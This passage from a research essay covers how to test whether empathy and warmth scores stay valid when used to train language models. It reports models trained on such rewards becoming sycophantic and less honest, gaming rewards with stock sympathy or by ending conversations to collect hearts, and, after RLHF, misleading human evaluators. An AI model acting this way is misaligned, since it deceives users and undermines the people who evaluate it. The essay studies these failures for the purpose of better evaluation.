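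Shi and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that a model can keep its accuracy when trained to be warm. They fine-tuned the same three small models on 4,803 examples from the kinds of task they later tested. When every training reply was written warmly, accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA changed by no more than 3 points in any model. But the gain in warmth was modest. On CounselBench, where an LLM judge rates replies to mental health questions, two models improved by 0.14 and 0.09 and the third fell by 0.39. Warm training on the ChatGPT conversations had raised the same scores by 0.81, 0.94 and 0.05. Gains were clearer on other empathy scorers, so the models became somewhat warmer, but it is uncertain whether they would have stayed as accurate with a larger change in warmth.

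The warm models did less well on honesty. They lost 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller losses could be due to chance, but all three models scored lower. Warm training on the ChatGPT conversations had shown no such loss compared with training on the original replies.

A second version of the training data matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when users insisted on a false view, and warm for emotional support. Models trained on this data did better on MASK than the uniformly warm ones. Llama's rate of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, though it still sided with the user more than 90% of the time.

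Matching tone to task removes warmth from replies to most questions where accuracy is easy to check. The woman who missed the care home's call needs warmth and accuracy in the same reply, because she is upset and the call may be urgent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real messages often mix such needs and that they assigned tone by dataset rather than by message.

They also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment, using a reward centred on empathy with extra terms for length and general quality. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, became more empathic by their measures but recalled fewer facts, was less honest about its beliefs and agreed with users slightly more often. This was a single run. The reward also did not score correctness, so one that scored both empathy and correctness might do better.

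## How to test whether a construct survives training

A construct survives training if a higher score afterwards still indicates more of the named construct. Testing this for an empathy score takes two comparisons, even if the reward also scores correctness. First, among the trained model's replies, those with higher scores should show more empathy, in whichever sense the developer means. Second, if the trained model outscores the untrained one, its replies should show more empathy too. A score can pass the first comparison and fail the second. For example, if training adds the same stock apology to every reply and all the scores rise together, the judge may still rank the new replies as well as it ranked the old ones, even though the rise doesn't reflect more empathy.

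### Stating the claim and choosing measures

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) turns the dual-validity framework into six stages, from defining the claim to reporting its limits. The workflow is meant for psychological research, but its advice on wording claims also applies to training. Lin recommends naming a measure after the behaviour it records, and using the human term only when someone has shown that the measure works the same way in people and models. A developer who followed this advice might claim that "replies fit the facts of the user's message better than before", which is easier to test than "the model is more empathic".

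The developer then needs measures that work differently from the judge, since agreement between unlike methods counts for more, as in the multitrait-multimethod table.

| Measure | Closest to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who don't know which model wrote a reply | Understanding shown in the text | They may like polish as much as the judge does |
| Reports from the people who wrote the messages | Feeling understood | Politeness and beliefs about who replied affect them |
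| Outcomes days or weeks later | Welfare | They are slow, and much else affects them |
| Changing a fact in the message to see whether the reply adapts | Understanding | It covers only facts that a tester can vary |

*EMPA* lists six assumptions that ordinary tests of AI agents make and that fail in emotional support: the relevant states are observable, goals stay fixed, success is verifiable, users cooperate, a stronger response is better, and optimising the metric does no harm. But a distressed person's state is hidden, and their needs change during a conversation. They may resist help, or seem better while the problem remains. Strong emotional language can increase their resistance, and models trained on a score may produce exaggerated sympathy. The list is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it gives good reasons to test whole conversations, include users who push back,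 and measure something after the conversation ends. *EMPA* relies on simulated users, so it can't provide that last measurement.

### Measuring before, during and after

The developer should take every measurement before training and repeat it at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Zhang and colleagues did this in their study of users who privately want validation. When half of the simulated users wanted it, the model had begun to endorse more at-fault posters by step 30. When only a quarter did, as in the usual setup, the change appeared at step 60 or step 100, depending on the run. A single check at step 30 would have missed this later change, and standard benchmarks did not detect it at all.

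The judge must stay the same throughout. Pita cites research in which a model labelled comments as concerning authority 96% more often than people did, but 38% less often than people after the researchers added worked examples to its prompt. Lin adds that a provider can update a model without notice. The safest procedure is to save the replies from every checkpoint and have one version of the judge score them all together, in random order.

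Even a fixed judge can treat two checkpoints differently. Psychologists call the property a developer needs measurement invariance. If $J$ is the judge's score and $C$ is the amount of the construct in a reply, then for every level $c$

$$E[J \mid C = c,\ \text{before}] = E[J \mid C = c,\ \text{after}]$$

Two replies that show equal understanding should get the same score on average, whichever checkpoint wrote them. Lin notes that researchers may need to establish this before they interpret differences between model versions as differences in the construct, $C$. Researchers can't observe $C$ directly, so they have to use the other measures as proxies.

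Finally, the developer should write down before training what would count as failure. Zhang and colleagues fixed most of their decision rules this way. One rule required an increase in endorsement in at least four of five main training runs. Another counted a change in discrimination as negligible if it was within 0.2 of zero. Two of their four estimates failed that test because discrimination might have improved by slightly more than 0.2. Without such a margin, a small study that finds no significant change could be mistaken for evidence that nothing changed.

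### Swapping the message

A score that reflects understanding should fall when the same reply is paired with a message it doesn't fit. Lee and colleagues put phrases such as "I know how you feel" into replies in 1,000 conversations about technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. The EPITOME classifier detected an emotional reaction in 992 of them.

A subtler swap of the same kind changes the woman's one missed call in two years to one every week. If the tester only rewords her message or changes an irrelevant detail, the score should stay the same. Reward models don't always pass this control. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model gave identical replies higher scores when the prompt described a white person or a man.

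A fall in the score can also mean that the judge scores every reply to the second message lower. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the ranking of its replies unchanged. Such a constant would not affect training with Group Relative Policy Optimization either, but it can spoil a swap test. The remedy is to take two messages, each with its own reply, and score all four combinations. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of reply $i$ under message $j$, then

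$$\text{fit} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{11} + s_{22}) - (s_{12} + s_{21})\big]$$

Suppose the first reply scores 8 under its own message and 5 under the second, while the second reply scores 6 under its own message and 9 under the first. The fit is ½[(8 + 6) − (5 + 9)] = 0, because the judge scores both replies 3 points higher under the first message. The first reply's lower score under the second message is therefore not a penalty for poor fit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski score each reply under its own prompt, a generic instruction, several wrong prompts and three paraphrases, which would also help separate fit from the message's general effect on scores.

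*EMPA*'s version of the test kept the conversation and reply the same but reversed some of the simulated user's priorities, for example by making the user dislike analysis and jargon. The score fell in 72.5% of 251 pairs. A simpler score without *EMPA*'s rubric fell in 29.1% and barely moved in 52.2%. The result favours *EMPA*'s method, but the median fall was only 0.17, compared with an average original score of 2.61. Every reply also started with a positive score, so some would probably have scored lower the second time by chance. Rescoring the replies with the user unchanged would show how many.

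### Changing the markers or the understanding

The next comparison holds the meaning of a reply fixed and changes its markers. *DynaCF* (2026) does this for reward models by rewriting the preferred reply in a pair to neutralise its tone, length or stock phrases while keeping its content. If the reward model then scores the other reply higher, its original ranking depended on style. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an LLM adds a behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An LLM that compares early and late replies, like CHERRL's detector, could suggest which markers to change.

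How much a score may change depends on what it is meant to measure. Adding "That sounds incredibly hard" to the specific reply should barely change a score for understanding, but it may justify a somewhat higher score for comfort.

*EMPA* includes a harsher test, which replaces a good reply with platitudes, slogans or psychological jargon. This adds markers but removes the substance. *EMPA*'s score fell in 81.6% of 98 cases. The simpler score rose by 1.65 points on average, so training a policy on it would have rewarded these replacements.

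The last comparison keeps the markers the same and varies the understanding. Two replies to the woman might be "I'm so sorry. One missed call in two years isn't neglect" and "I'm so sorry. Missing calls for two years isn't neglect". They have the same apology, tone and length, but the second misreads her message. A judge of understanding should clearly prefer the first.

Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, ran a similar test on 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. A retrained EPITOME classifier did not reliably score the more specific replies higher on interpretations (p = 0.16). With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The classifier also never assigned the middle level to any of 617 test replies, so it was unlikely to detect a partial improvement.

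Jisun concludes from this that a measure must detect a difference known to exist before anyone uses it to claim that understanding did not change. The same rule applies to human judges. Jisun altered a model's internal activations, which raised its automated score for emotional reactions by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2. Six volunteers then judged the replies to test whether readers noticed the change. But on practice pairs made to differ in warmth, they picked the intended reply only 23 times out of 42, so their judgments of the altered replies couldn't show whether the change was noticeable.

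### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a model on an LLM judge's empathy score and claims that users will feel better understood. Before training, 400 people who have written about a problem each rate one reply, and their ratings correlate 0.6 with the judge's scores. A reply that the judge scores one standard deviation higher therefore gets a rating 0.6 standard deviations higher on average. If that relationship holds, recipients' ratings should rise 0.6 times as much as the judge's score in these units. At each checkpoint, 400 new people rate replies without knowing which version of the model wrote them.

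| Step | Rise in judge's score | Expected rise in recipients' ratings | Actual rise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.47) |
| 60 | 1.1 | 0.66 | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.34) |

The developer decided in advance that the score would pass if the whole interval lay above half the expected rise, and fail if the whole interval lay below it. At step 30 this threshold is 0.18, and the score passes. At step 60 the threshold is 0.33, which falls inside the interval, so the result is undecided. At step 100 the threshold is 0.45, and the score fails. Recipients feel slightly better understood than before training, but the rise of 1.5 standard deviations in the judge's score greatly overstates the improvement.

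With only 100 people in each group, the last interval would run from −0.08 to 0.48 and the result would be inconclusive. The developer should also check that recipients were not already rating the first model near the top of the scale, which would leave little room to report an improvement.

The marker test can help explain the failure. Suppose adding a sympathetic closing line to a reply raises the judge's score by 0.8 points, and the share of replies with one grew from 10% to 90% during training. If the line's effect is similar in every reply, it accounts for about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 points of the 1.5-point rise.

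### When a correlation falls by itself

The developer might instead compare correlations and find that the one between judge and recipients has dropped from 0.60 before training to 0.29 at step 100. Range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when one of the measures varies less, may explain this drop even if validity has not fallen. For example, height predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

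Suppose that training has made all the replies score high, so that the standard deviation of the judge's scores has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. If each extra point from the judge still goes with 0.6 points from recipients, and recipients' ratings are as scattered around that line as before, the correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{0.6^2 \times 0.4^2 + (1 - 0.6^2)}} \approx 0.29$$

The whole drop could therefore come from the narrower range. The standard correction reverses this calculation. If $r$ is the correlation at the checkpoint and $u$ is the old standard deviation divided by the new one, here 2.5, then

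$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

The correction restores a correlation of 0.29 to 0.60, but it would raise one of 0.10 to only 0.24, which would suggest a real loss. The correction also magnifies uncertainty. With 400 recipients, the interval around the corrected 0.60 runs from about 0.44 to 0.71.

The formula for correcting range restriction assumes that the relationship is a straight line over the whole range, that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, and that the range narrowed because of selection on the judge's score. A rating scale with a maximum can break the first two assumptions, because replies of different quality bunch together near the top. The third assumption fits an employer who hires everyone above a cut-off and later compares their test scores with their work, but it fits training poorly because the trained model writes new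 replies instead of keeping the best of the old ones. Even when the corrected figure shows that range restriction is enough to explain a drop, it can't establish that the construct survived.

A correlation also doesn't measure shifts in the average level. In the worked example, the judge may rank the replies at step 100 as accurately as before, even though recipients rate them 0.7 points lower than their scores predict. The developer should therefore check the slope and height of the line relating recipients' ratings to the judge's scores, as well as the scatter around it. Including some deliberately weak replies at each checkpoint would widen the range of scores and make the slope easier to estimate.

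### Studies with real recipients

No published study seems to have trained a model on a score for empathy, politeness or warmth and asked real recipients, before and after training, whether they felt understood. Most human checks are small and rely on people outside the conversation. In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026), three annotators compared 40 pairs of dialogues in each setting. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), three professional annotators ranked conversations in which GPT-5 played the person seeking help.

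In the nearest thing to a full test, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would respond to a message with a heart emoji (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on this score, the reward model's average score correlated 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. By ordinary standards, that is excellent evidence that the score is a valid predictor of hearts.

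Han and colleagues then trained versions of a model with no weight, a small weight or a larger weight on the score, and randomly assigned users to them. Users gave 9.7% more hearts with the small weight and 28% more with the larger one. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell by 4% and 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and in some conversations the model with the larger weight said goodbye at every turn. In the heart reward model's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart.

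The score still predicted at least the direction of change in hearts, but hearts became a weaker sign of satisfaction. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A model that ends conversations early can receive hearts without making users more likely to return.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed recipients for longer. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a Llama model that either sought or avoided a relationship with the user, and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. They changed the models' internal activations instead of training them on a reward, so the study can't show what optimisation does, but it does show how much the choice of measure matters. In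 the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Over the month, those versions scored about 10 points higher for making people feel connected and understood, but they were no more helpful, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. A developer who measured engagement only in the first conversation would have overestimated the models' lasting appeal, and one who measured only whether people felt understood might have inferred a benefit to welfare that the study did not find.

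### Cost, gaming and lost independence

Few research groups can test with recipients at every checkpoint. Kirk and colleagues needed thousands of people and a month, and Han and colleagues needed at least a million prompts for each version because hearts are so rare. The swap and marker tests need only a judge and some edited text, so a developer can run them often and test with recipients only at the start, the end and any checkpoint that looks suspicious. Recipients should be told the same thing about who is replying each time, because Kumar and colleagues note that people feel less heard when they think a reply came from an AI.

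Training can also inflate human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training raised evaluators' approval of a model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points in question answering and programming, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators also became more likely to confidently accept wrong answers. The problem was detectable because those tasks had correct answers. Experts judging empathy have no answer key, so a fluent misreading of someone's situation could fool them more easily. They can partly check for this by changing a fact in the message and seeing whether the response changes appropriately.

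Separate measures can also stop being independent. *EMPA* began as an evaluation, but its design allowed for use in training, and *MICA* (2026) adapted it into a training environment in the same month. The *EMPA* score of a model trained in that environment is no longer outside evidence.

This can happen even if nobody trains on the measure. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models that recipients would like equally well, and estimates each one's average rating with a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations. The best of the 20 will appear about 0.19 standard deviations better than average through luck alone, which is nearly as large as the gain recipients reported at step 100 in the worked example. Repeated selection also favours whatever tricks work on that measure. A developer who uses recipients' ratings to choose a checkpoint should therefore estimate its quality again with new recipients,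 and also use at least one different kind of measure that played no part in earlier decisions.
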